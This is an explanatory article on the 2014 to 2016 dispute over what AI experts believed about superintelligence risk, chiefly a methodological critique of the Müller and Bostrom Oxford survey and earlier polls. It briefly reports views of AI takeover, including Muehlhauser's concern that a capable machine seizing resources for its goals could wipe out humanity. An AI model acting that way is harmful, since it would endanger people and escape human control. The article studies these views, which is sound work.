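# Disputes over what surveyed AI experts believed about superintelligence risk, 2014 to 2016

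## What was in dispute and what a survey can measure

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His definition left open whether such an intellect would run on a computer or have subjective experiences. Between 2014 and 2016, scientists, philosophers and technology executives argued in public about whether anyone would ever build a superintelligence and whether it might cause human extinction. No experiment could settle these questions, and each side said that AI experts agreed with it.

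Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a best-seller according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), brought the argument to the general public. As summarised in Brundage's *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), the book argues that the default outcome of building a superintelligence would probably be catastrophic, and that avoiding this would take great care in design and governance. Much of the worry rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Bostrom thought this worth examining with the utmost seriousness even if its probability were only moderately small.

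In August 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Readers shared or favourited the tweet thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told an interviewer that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", which the BBC reported in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also expressed concern in January 2015 while answering questions on Reddit. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence* quoted his answer, which was more measured than the headlines and placed the worry a few decades after machines have started to do many people's jobs.

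Within days, the journalist Erik Sofge responded in Popular Science with *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). After interviewing a few people who build learning systems, he concluded that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the destruction of humanity by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction" in an article that Polhemus (2015) summarised in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*.

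The complaint about credentials had some basis. Conitzer (2016), himself an AI researcher at Duke University, agreed in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* that people outside core AI research had raised most of the concerns. But he also wrote that AI researchers had mostly stayed out of the debate, though some cautiously accepted parts of the case. The others' silence is poor evidence of what they believed. The worried side could also cite experts. *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Scientific American's review of Bostrom's book, said that most experts expected strong machine intelligence before the end of the century.

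### Four claims

The two camps often failed to contradict each other, because the dispute had at least four claims in it:

- Superintelligence is possible.
- It is near.
- It would be dangerous.
- People should start working on the danger now.

Whether a machine milestone is "near" depends on which milestone is meant, and pollsters usually chose one well short of superintelligence. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They wrote the definition for the Oxford survey, a questionnaire they sent out in 2012 and 2013. A machine could meet this definition and still be far from outthinking everybody.

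The sceptics did not all deny the same claim. Sherman (2015), in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, collected statements from five people who thought the worries overblown. Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the machine-intelligence company Numenta, said there would be no intelligence explosion and no existential threat, but then tied this to "the coming decades" and added that people could easily change direction if new threats appeared. This denies that the danger is near and needs work now, but barely addresses what a superintelligence would do in 2100. Eric Horvitz, a managing director at Microsoft Research, did address the danger. He said he didn't think people would lose control, because developers would be very proactive about how they fielded AI systems, which is close to what the worried camp was asking for.

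Littman told Sherman that predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" were unrealistic. Luke Muehlhauser, who was on the other side of the dispute, agreed with him on this point. Muehlhauser was at the time the director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, he wrote that HLMI probably wouldn't wake up or turn malicious. He worried instead that a capable machine would use all the resources it could get to pursue its goals, and that this could wipe out humanity as a side effect, without any ill will.

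Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), questioned whether superintelligence was possible at all. In a reply to Sofge that Brundage quotes, he suggested that exponentially growing complexity might one day halt progress in AI research. Computers might then be as smart as people, with quick access to far more knowledge, but get no smarter. He also said nobody knew enough to offer more than informed guesses.

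The most common confusion was between thinking superintelligence was near and thinking it was dangerous. A hypothetical researcher surveyed in 2015 might give HLMI a 5% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 50% chance by 2115. She might also think that, if it arrived, there would be a 20% chance of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A journalist who asked her whether superintelligence was coming soon would count her as unworried. Yet her own figures imply a 10% chance (0.5 × 0.2) that HLMI arrives by 2115 and brings catastrophe, which few people would consider negligible. If she also thought that making HLMI safe would take sixty years of research, work begun in 2015 would finish in 2075. That is forty years before the date by which she gives HLMI even odds of arriving, but too late if it arrived before 2075. These beliefs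 are consistent with each other, as are those of a colleague who expects HLMI by 2030 and thinks it will be very good for humanity.

Muehlhauser wrote that he and Bostrom both expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to, but wanted research to begin anyway because they thought the work would take several decades, much like managing climate change. Brundage complained that the many articles debunking Musk and Gates by pointing to the limits of present-day AI missed this argument. A sceptic can still reject it by holding that research done so early would be useless or that the problem will turn out to be easy, but not merely because HLMI is a long way off.

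### How to read an opinion survey

A survey can tell these claims apart only if the pollster asks about them separately, and even then the figures need care.

The term "AI experts" is too loose to define a survey's population, meaning the people the pollster sets out to ask. Conitzer recounts that many machine-learning researchers no longer wanted the label "AI" after earlier promises had failed and funding had dried up. A pollster can survey researchers with highly cited papers, members of a professional society, or everybody at a conference on building humanlike machines, and will probably get different answers from each group.

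The response rate is the share of people asked who answered. A low rate is worrying because it can lead to non-response bias, where the results are skewed because people who didn't answer hold different views from those who did. In a poll on superintelligence, the direction of this bias isn't obvious, because someone who finds the subject silly might delete the email or might be eager to reply and say so.

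Nonresponse can skew a survey's result, and the largest possible error can be calculated. Suppose a pollster writes to 100 researchers, 40 answer, and 30 of those 40 call the risk negligible. The headline figure is 75%. The share among all 100 would be 30% if none of the 60 who didn't answer held that view, and 90% if all of them did. Without some assumption about those 60, the true share could lie anywhere between these worst-case bounds.

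If a fraction *r* of the people asked reply and a fraction *p* of those replies favour a view, the share of everyone asked who hold that view lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). The distance between these bounds is always 1 − *r*, or 60 percentage points when 40% reply. So when half or fewer reply, even unanimous replies cannot prove that most of the people asked hold the view. For example, 40 identical answers from 100 people give bounds of 40% and 100%.

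This standard is deliberately harsh. It allows for the possibility that all 60 silent researchers agree, which nobody seriously believes. If half of them shared the view in the example, the total would be 60%. A pollster who knows something about them, such as their age or field, can argue for a figure like that, but the argument then depends on that information as well as the replies. The bounds also apply only to the hundred people on the mailing list, not to researchers whom the pollster never contacted.

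Wording matters as much as turnout. A conditional question asks respondents to assume something, for instance that HLMI will exist, before they judge its effects. This lets a person who thinks HLMI unlikely give a useful answer about harm, but readers have to remember the assumption. A respondent who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe given HLMI would give the same overall chance only if certain that HLMI will come. A framing effect is a change in the answers caused by the wording or format of the question. A pollster who offers only "within 25 years" and "more than 25 years" cannot distinguish a forecast of 30 years from one of 300.

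People also confuse the share of respondents who hold a view with the average probability that respondents assign. Suppose ten researchers give existential catastrophe an average probability of 10%. All ten might have answered 10%, or one might have answered 100% and the other nine zero. "One expert in ten expects catastrophe" is true only in the second case. In the first, nobody expects catastrophe, but everybody sees an appreciable chance of it. The median (the middle answer when the answers are put in order) is 10% in the first case and zero in the second, so it matters whether a survey reports the average or the median.

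### Polls before 2012

People had been polling computer scientists about this for decades. In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported on a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. He gave so little detail about the method that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself, as AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes. Respondents estimated how many years it would take for machine intelligence to reach adult human level. Müller and Bostrom read the answers off Michie's graph as percentages: 1 for ten years, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. Those add up to 62, and AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* counts 63 respondents, so they are probably numbers of people. Either way, the answers split roughly three ways between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty.

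The poll also had a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". So a sizeable minority of the computer scientists who answered already took the danger seriously in 1972, but Michie did not report how many answered.

In June 1972 Michie and nine other men from machine-intelligence research and neighbouring industries met on Lake Como to discuss threats to humanity from machines of human-comparable intelligence. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a historical study of the group, reports that they put off any remedy until technology was more capable. The study argues that their claim that it was "too early" was disingenuous and partly motivated by fears for their funding. Whether or not they were sincere,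 the episode shows that people can say a technology could be dangerous without concluding that work on the danger should start now.

In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College that marked fifty years of the field, put multiple-choice questions to the audience through wireless voting devices. The voters ranged from surviving founders of AI to graduate students. One question was about the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 votes, 41% were for "more than 50 years" and 41% for "never". "Never" received a smaller share on two related questions that day. It drew 21% of 89 votes on when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought on a machine, and 14% of 110 votes on when they would understand the brain's architecture well enough to do so. The three questions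 differ in substance, and different numbers of people voted, so this is not a clean test of a framing effect. Still, anyone who quotes the 41% for "never" as the share of researchers who thought humanlike AI impossible is using the most demanding wording of the three, which requires far more of a machine than HLMI does.

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 people at a March 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the project of building machines with broad, humanlike ability. One milestone in the survey was the Turing test, which a machine passes if people conversing with it take it for a human. The median respondent gave a machine a 10% chance of passing by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes a problem with the sample, which is that people who attend such a conference are probably there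 because they are optimistic about how soon AGI will arrive.

The respondents were optimistic about dates but did not agree about safety. They estimated the chance of an outcome bad for humanity if the first machine to pass the test came from an open-source project, the United States military or a commercial company. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine article, reported that four of the 21 put the chance above 60% in all three cases. Only four gave the same figure for all three, so for most of the group the danger depended on who built the machine.

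They also mention a 2007 online poll by the entrepreneur Bruce Klein, which drew 888 responses. Most respondents expected human-level AI within half a century. According to *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011), optimists about AI dominated the poll. The large number of responses helps very little, because the respondents were still volunteers who chose to take part.

Sandberg and Bostrom ran their own poll at an Oxford conference in January 2011. They set a higher bar than HLMI: a machine able to replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median answers were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. On consequences, the probabilities were concentrated on "extremely good" and "extremely bad". The individual forms showed that many respondents had put heavy weight on both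 extremes, so they did not divide into two opposing factions.

The poll brought in 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%, so roughly 85 people could have replied. Two of the 35, or 6%, implied that human-level machines would never come. Depending on how the nonrespondents would have answered, the share across the whole conference could be anywhere from about 2% to 61%. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged this sort of weakness and advised readers to take the results with "a large grain of salt". Müller and Bostrom later gave small samples from specific groups as one of their reasons for trying again with a wider set of people.

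## When experts expected human-level machines: the Oxford survey

Müller and Bostrom emailed their questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. Both worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Bostrom planned to use the results in his forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*. People who didn't reply got a reminder after ten days and a final one after twenty. The four groups had 549 members, of whom 170 (31%) responded.

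### Who answered

| Group | Members asked | Responses | Response rate | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 25% |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 42% |
| EETN | 250 | 26 | 10% | 15% |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% | 17% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 100% |

PT-AI stands for "Philosophy and Theory of AI", a conference Müller organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. He and Bostrom wrote to its 88 participants more than a year later. They described the participants as mostly theory-minded people who did little technical work and often distrusted claims that progress in AI would be easy. About fifteen had come for a workshop on philosophy and the web, and some of these never replied.

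The AGI group had come to Oxford in December 2012 for two conferences on artificial general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom had organised one and hosted the other. They announced the survey at the meeting and sent it out about ten days later, which probably helps explain the high response rate. Nearly all of the group did technical work, but they also believed that AI researchers should go back to pursuing general intelligence directly, a view held by only a small minority of the field at the time.

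EETN is the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional body that admits only published researchers. The surveyors couldn't get its members' individual addresses, so they sent the request to the association's mailing list in April 2013 and couldn't tell which members had answered.

For the TOP100 group, Müller and Bostrom took a ranking of AI authors by total citations from Microsoft Academic Search, a search engine for scholarly papers. They removed authors who had died, added names to bring the list back to 100, and looked up email addresses on the web. The people on the list were senior, older than the average academic and mostly technical, and many worked in the United States. Of the groups surveyed, this one is the most relevant to what leading AI researchers believed, but only 29 of its members responded.

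The figures here come from Müller and Bostrom's paper, and some summaries of the survey give different ones. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* appears to contain two copying errors. It gives the PT-AI response rate as 43%, when 43 is the number of people who answered, and it gives the TOP100 the same three dates as the whole sample.

Of the 170 responses, 115 (68%) came from the two conference groups, whose members had attended a conference that one or both of the surveyors had organised or hosted. The PT-AI group leaned sceptical and the AGI group leaned the other way, so it would be unfair to call them a friendly audience. But they had all chosen to travel to a meeting about the theory or prospects of thinking machines, which most people who work on AI never do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, lists the Oxford survey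 among the major ones and warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

Of the survey's 170 respondents, 107 gave computer science as their home discipline, 20 gave philosophy and 14 gave psychology or cognitive science. Respondents rated their own expertise in technical AI work at an average of 6.26 on a scale from 0 to 9.

The total also counts some people more than once. A person who belonged to two of the groups received one email, but Müller and Bostrom entered the answers under both groups. The survey therefore had somewhat fewer than 170 respondents.

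### What the form asked

Müller and Bostrom worried that most obvious wordings would annoy people or bias their answers. They doubted that intelligence could be measured on a single scale, and they expected the phrase "human-level intelligence" to meet resistance. Existing terms, such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", would have linked the questionnaire to particular camps. So they coined a new term, HLMI, and defined it by a machine's ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

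The surveyors also wanted to avoid the term "artificial intelligence", but it ended up in the title of the form. They used it again in their letter to the TOP100, where they said that the results would appear in the book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Recipients could easily guess what one of the surveyors thought about the subject before deciding whether to reply.

The definition is ambiguous. Müller and Bostrom admitted that they should have specified whether "most" meant most of the professions that exist or the professions that most working people do. A machine that could replace actuaries, translators, patent lawyers and workers in hundreds of other small desk-bound professions might meet the definition on the first reading but not on the second, because so many people drive, clean, cook and care for others.

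"Typical human" is no clearer. A typical human can't perform surgery, so on a literal reading a machine that can't perform it either would match one. Presumably most respondents took the phrase to mean a typical member of the profession. One expert wrote back that they didn't know what a typical human was, but the surveyors persuaded this person to answer anyway.

The form had only four questions about AI, because Müller and Bostrom thought a short form would bring in more replies. The questions covered the research approaches that might lead to HLMI, the date of its arrival, the speed of any further step to superintelligence, and whether the long-run effect on humanity would be good or bad. The question about approaches came first so that people would think about what building HLMI would involve before they named a date.

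Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked. Cognitive science was the most popular, at 48%, while 40% chose artificial neural networks, the technology behind nearly all of the progress since. The groups mostly gave similar answers, but 46% of the AGI group chose whole brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a human brain into software, and nobody in the TOP100 did. The two groups evidently had quite different ideas of how HLMI might come about, even though both consisted mainly of technical people. The approaches respondents chose had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave.

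For the timing question, respondents were to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and say by what year they would see a 10%, 50% and 90% "probability for such HLMI to exist". For each probability, they picked a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked a box marked "never".

Asking for three dates is a good design because it shows how unsure each person is. Two people might both give 2050 as their 50% date, while one gives 2060 as the 90% date and the other gives 2300. But the question was conditional, so someone who thought a nuclear war might well halt research had to set that possibility aside. The answers should therefore run a bit earlier than the same people's overall forecasts.

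### The dates they gave

The table shows the median year for each probability, with the mean in brackets.

| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 (2043) | 2048 (2092) | 2080 (2247) |
| AGI | 2022 (2033) | 2040 (2073) | 2065 (2130) |
| EETN | 2020 (2033) | 2050 (2097) | 2093 (2292) |
| TOP100 | 2024 (2034) | 2050 (2072) | 2070 (2168) |
| All | 2022 (2036) | 2040 (2081) | 2075 (2183) |

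Every mean is later than its median, sometimes by more than a century, because respondents could give a year thousands of years away but not one before 2012. If 28 of 29 people answer 2050 and one answers 5000, the median is 2050 but the mean is about 2152. The medians are therefore a better guide to what a middling respondent thought, since the means mostly reflect how late a few people's answers were.

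The groups' median dates for a 10% chance fall within four years of each other, but their medians for a 90% chance span 28 years, from 2065 for the AGI group to 2093 for the Greek association. Individuals differed far more than groups did. The standard deviation of the 50% dates, which measures how widely the answers scatter around their mean, was 153 years for the whole sample and 110 years within the TOP100. A few extreme answers inflate these figures too, but the respondents clearly didn't agree on a date.

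Two respondents (1.2%) ticked "never" for the 10% date, seven (4.1%) for the 50% date and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% date. Ticking "never" for the 90% date means only that the respondent thought the probability would never get that high. That person might still consider HLMI 80% likely, so the 16.5% should not be read as the share of experts who thought HLMI impossible. The seven who ticked "never" for the 50% date did doubt that HLMI would ever come.

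Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of both the medians and the means. They had to exclude them from the means, because "never" can't be averaged with a year, but a median depends only on the order of the answers, so it could have counted "never" as later than any year. If all 170 respondents filled in the 90% line, then 142 gave a year, and 2075 is the median of those 142. Including the 28 "nevers" would move the median past about 60% of the dated answers, so it should be somewhat later than 2075. The 50% median would hardly move, because there are only seven "nevers" to add.

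Some answers were also careless or confused. On the question about approaches, about 30 respondents (17.8%) ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only seven ticked "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would be 50% likely. At least 23 of the 30 must have either named a year or skipped that line. Small differences between the dates probably don't mean much.

### What pooling did to the 50% date

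The overall median of 2040 is a decade earlier than the TOP100's median of 2050. The difference is due to the AGI group, which had a median of 2040 and supplied 42% of the responses, far more than any other group. The other three groups had medians of 2048, 2050 and 2050.

These weights resulted from the size of each mailing list and how many people on it answered, not from a deliberate choice. If the Greek association had responded at the same rate as the AGI group, it would have supplied about 160 responses instead of 26, and the overall median would probably have been much closer to 2050. A simple average of the four groups' medians, which counts each group equally, is 2047.

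Pooling the groups made some estimates later than those of the TOP100, the most cited authors. The TOP100's median for a 90% chance was 2070, against 2075 for the whole sample, and its mean for a 50% chance was 2072, against 2081. The TOP100 gave later dates for a 50% chance than the AGI enthusiasts did, but fewer of them than of the PT-AI and Greek groups gave very distant dates. For a 50% chance, the same 170 responses produced a median of 2040, which someone could quote to make experts sound bullish, and a mean of 2081, which could make them sound cautious.

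In the abstract of the full paper, Müller and Bostrom wrote that the median estimate for even odds was "around 2040-2050", which seems fair because that range covers both the pooled figure and the TOP100's. In the abstract of the short version, which came out in 2014, they made a stronger claim, reporting "an agreement among experts" that AI systems would probably reach overall human ability around those dates. "Agreement" is hard to reconcile with a standard deviation of 153 years, and "overall human ability" sounds like more than being able to do most professions.

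Another reason to be wary of 2040 is that, as Müller and Bostrom themselves noted, predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever they are made. The pooled median was 27 or 28 years after the survey, which fits this pattern fairly well, while the TOP100's median of 37 years fits it less well.

### From HLMI to superintelligence

In a separate question, respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. They gave the probability that, within two years and within thirty years of that point, there would be "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". This is less demanding than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which covers practically every field, but it is the closest equivalent in the survey.

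| Group | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 10% | 75% |

These figures are also medians. All four groups, including the AGI group, thought a very fast jump unlikely, so an intelligence explosion that takes months had little support. They disagreed most about the thirty-year figure, where the AGI group was close to certain and the most cited authors gave about even odds.

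Pooling matters more here than it did for the dates. The overall median of 75% sounds like a confident expectation, and Müller and Bostrom wrote in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI. The TOP100's median of 50% doesn't support that claim, because a typical respondent in this group thought a thirty-year transition was about as likely as not.

According to the paper, experts think superintelligence is "likely to come in a few decades". The survey had no question about when superintelligence would arrive, but the other answers allow a rough check. A respondent who gave the overall median answers would see a 90% chance of HLMI by 2075 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI. If she thought the 75% chance was the same whenever HLMI arrived, her answers would imply at least a 67.5% chance of superintelligence by 2105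 (0.9 × 0.75).

Her chance of superintelligence by 2070 is much less certain. She gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, so the same calculation gives at least 37.5% by 2070. The true figure could be much higher, because superintelligence might follow HLMI in less than thirty years. A colleague who gave the TOP100's median answers would put superintelligence at 25% or more by 2080 and 45% or more by 2100. These are all minimums, so they don't contradict the paper's conclusion, but they show that "likely" within "a few decades" goes beyond what the respondents were asked, especially for the TOP100. Even the lowest of these figures is far from the view that superintelligence is science fiction.

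### The people who didn't answer

In their letter to the TOP100, Müller and Bostrom wrote that the survey would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion". They asked people to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". But 71 of the 100 did not respond, so the survey fell far short of the participation they said it needed.

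People who thought HLMI unlikely, or thought the whole idea confused, may have been the least likely to respond. At least one such critic refused in writing. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, notably in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, had been a keynote speaker at the PT-AI conference. He replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". He said any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and showed no understanding of how all work in AI had failed. Müller and Bostrom printed his refusal with his permission and called it characteristic.

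If many of the non-respondents thought as Dreyfus did, the published dates are too early. To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the TOP100, and urged them by personal email to answer. They left out the AGI group because it already seemed biased in the opposite direction, and the Greek association because they didn't know which members had replied. They received three more answers, one from PT-AI and two from the TOP100.

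The paper gives these answers only as differences from each group's figures, but it is simple to work backwards. The two latecomers from the TOP100 gave, on average, a 10% chance of HLMI by 2015, 50% by 2025 and 90% by 2030. These are startlingly early dates, decades ahead of the group's medians for even odds and for 90%. The one from PT-AI was more cautious, with a 10% date of 2031 and a 90% date in the 2240s. (The published differences for this person's 50% date don't agree with each other. Working from the group's mean gives 2083, and working from its median gives 2103.)

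Müller and Bostrom said they found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but conceded that such a small sample "forbids confident judgment". The concession matters because even if 60% of the TOP100 authors who did not respond expected HLMI later than the group's median, two of them picked at random would both expect it earlier about one time in six (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16).

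These two were not really a random sample. The surveyors chose the 28 non-respondents at random, but 25 of them still did not reply. The three who were persuaded by a personal appeal may well have had more in common with the original respondents than with someone like Dreyfus, who would have refused however often they asked. The follow-up had the same problem as the survey, with an even lower response rate of 11%.

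The worst-case bounds still apply. Roughly 15 of the 29 respondents in the TOP100 gave HLMI at least even odds of arriving by 2050. Among all hundred, the share who held that view could be as low as 15% or as high as 86%, depending on the 71 who did not respond. Neither extreme is plausible, but these data could not disprove a critic's suspicion that most of the leading authors put HLMI much later than 2050 or thought the question silly, or an enthusiast's suspicion of the reverse.

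Müller and Bostrom were open about much of this. They told readers to take the results with "some grains of salt", and said they had set out to "gauge the perception" among experts, not to produce well-founded predictions. The survey did show that at least a couple of dozen of the most cited people in AI were willing to put dates on HLMI, and that about half of them gave it even odds of arriving by 2050, so it was wrong to say in 2014 that no serious AI researcher expected such machines this century.

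### The dates seen from late 2026

The first of the survey's overall dates, 2022, passed without anyone having built HLMI, and forecasters writing in 2026 still place comparable machines in the future. That doesn't make the 10% date a mistake, because anyone who gives HLMI a 10% chance of existing by 2022 also gives it a 90% chance of not existing by then.

The passing of 2022 without HLMI should have shifted the later dates a little. Someone whose answers matched the overall medians gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. Once 2022 had passed without it, the chance of seeing it by 2040 fell to about 44% (the remaining 40 percentage points out of 90), if the person had learned nothing else. But anyone who followed AI after 2022 learned much more, and nearly all of it was evidence for earlier dates.

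The 2040 median now falls between two quite different sets of forecasts. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did happen, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

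These experts seem more cautious than the Oxford sample, despite thirteen more years of progress, but the two medians measure different things and neither refutes the other. The institute set a much higher bar. Its AGI must outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a human. Its definition is easier to meet in one respect, because it excludes physical work, which HLMI doesn't entirely exclude.

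Other forecasters expect powerful AI much sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They published this in November, after the evaluation group METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI was speeding up the work. White-collar work is not all work, so this AI might not count as HLMI on every reading of "most human professions", but it would still be very capable and would arrive more than a decade before 2040. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, listed several other people who had shortened their forecasts that month, but also noted that there were many sceptics.

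Recent progress favours the earlier dates for human-level machines. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of results and found that superforecasters, the public and, to a lesser degree, AI experts had underestimated progress. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters on the institute's panel expected a lower score, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

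Mathematics problems are very different from nursing or plumbing, so repeatedly beating forecasts on tests like this one is weaker evidence about HLMI than it might seem. These results still make 2040 look late for a 50% chance of HLMI, and the TOP100's 2050 later still. If HLMI arrives before 2030, the people who gave those dates will have been wrong by at least ten or twenty years in their central guess. They won't have been completely surprised, since the median TOP100 respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2024.

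## What the Oxford respondents said about harm

In the last of the form's four questions about AI, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume "that such HLMI will at some point exist" and to judge how positive or negative its overall impact on humanity would be "in the long run". Respondents gave a probability, as a whole percentage, for each of five options: "extremely good", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". A running total on the page stayed red until the five percentages added up to 100.

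This format let respondents assign probabilities to both good and bad outcomes. Someone who thought HLMI would probably be wonderful but might kill everybody could put 70% on "extremely good" and 30% on "extremely bad". A yes-or-no question about whether AI is dangerous would not have recorded that split.

The scale did have a gap near the bottom. A respondent might have feared a war, fought with HLMI, that would kill a billion people but leave humanity able to recover. "On balance bad" seems far too mild for that, but the only worse option included the words "existential catastrophe". The form didn't define the term, so respondents who had never read Bostrom had to guess how bad a catastrophe he meant. "Extremely good" had no such term attached, which made it easier to choose.

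### HLMI or superintelligence?

Müller and Bostrom printed the answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", although the question was about HLMI. In their abstract, they report a prediction that superintelligence will follow HLMI in less than thirty years, and then a chance of about one in three that "this development" will be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Most readers will take this to mean that the experts were judging superintelligence. In his book, Bostrom correctly labelled the same answers as the long-term impact of HLMI.

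The difference could be large for someone who doubts that HLMI leads to superintelligence. A researcher might give it a 50% chance of ever doing so, and put the chance of catastrophe at 30% if it does and 2% if it doesn't. She should then enter 16% on the form (0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2%). Under the paper's heading, readers would take 16% as her estimate for superintelligence, which is about half her actual estimate. The heading can also mislead in the other direction. A colleague who expects HLMI to cause mass unemployment might put 40% on "on balance bad" without having any view about superintelligence.

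The TOP100's median chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI was 50%, so many of the futures this group rated would have had no superintelligence for at least that long. But the harm question came straight after the one about superintelligence, and the phrase "in the long run" prompts people to think about whatever comes after HLMI. Many respondents probably had superintelligence in mind, but their answers don't show how many.

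### One in three or one in five?

The table shows the mean probability, in percent, that each group gave to each outcome. The last column adds the two bad outcomes together.

| Group | Extremely good | Good on balance | Neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad | Either bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 | 35 |
| AGI | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| EETN | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 | 19 |
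| TOP100 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| All | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 | 31 |

Every group gave good outcomes a higher probability than bad ones, though the PT-AI group's figures were close, at 41% and 35%. The "one in three" in the abstract is the overall figure of 31%, rounded up. Müller and Bostrom had already used that phrase in the short version of 2014, so it was in circulation throughout the dispute.

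No group gave a figure close to 31%. The two conference groups, PT-AI and AGI, were at 35% and 36%, and the Greek association and the TOP100 were at 19% and 21%. The overall figure therefore depends on how many people from each group replied. Weighting each group by its number of responses gives (43 × 35 + 72 × 36 + 26 × 19 + 29 × 21) / 170, or 30.6%. The 115 responses from the conference groups average 35.6%, which is roughly the "one in three" of the headline, and the other 55 average 20.1%, or about one in five.

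Other weights would have been just as defensible. Weighting each group equally gives 28%. If the Greek association's members had replied at the same rate as the AGI group, and the additional respondents had answered like those who did reply, the overall figure would have been about 25%.

The gap is wider for catastrophe alone, where the conference groups average about 22% and the other two about 7%. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reported the survey in this way, giving around 20% for people in speculative fields and around 7% for those in normal technical research. This is a much better summary than the pooled 18%, which no group but PT-AI came near. (The 18% is also slightly odd. The published group figures imply 17%, and rounding or skipped answers may account for the difference.)

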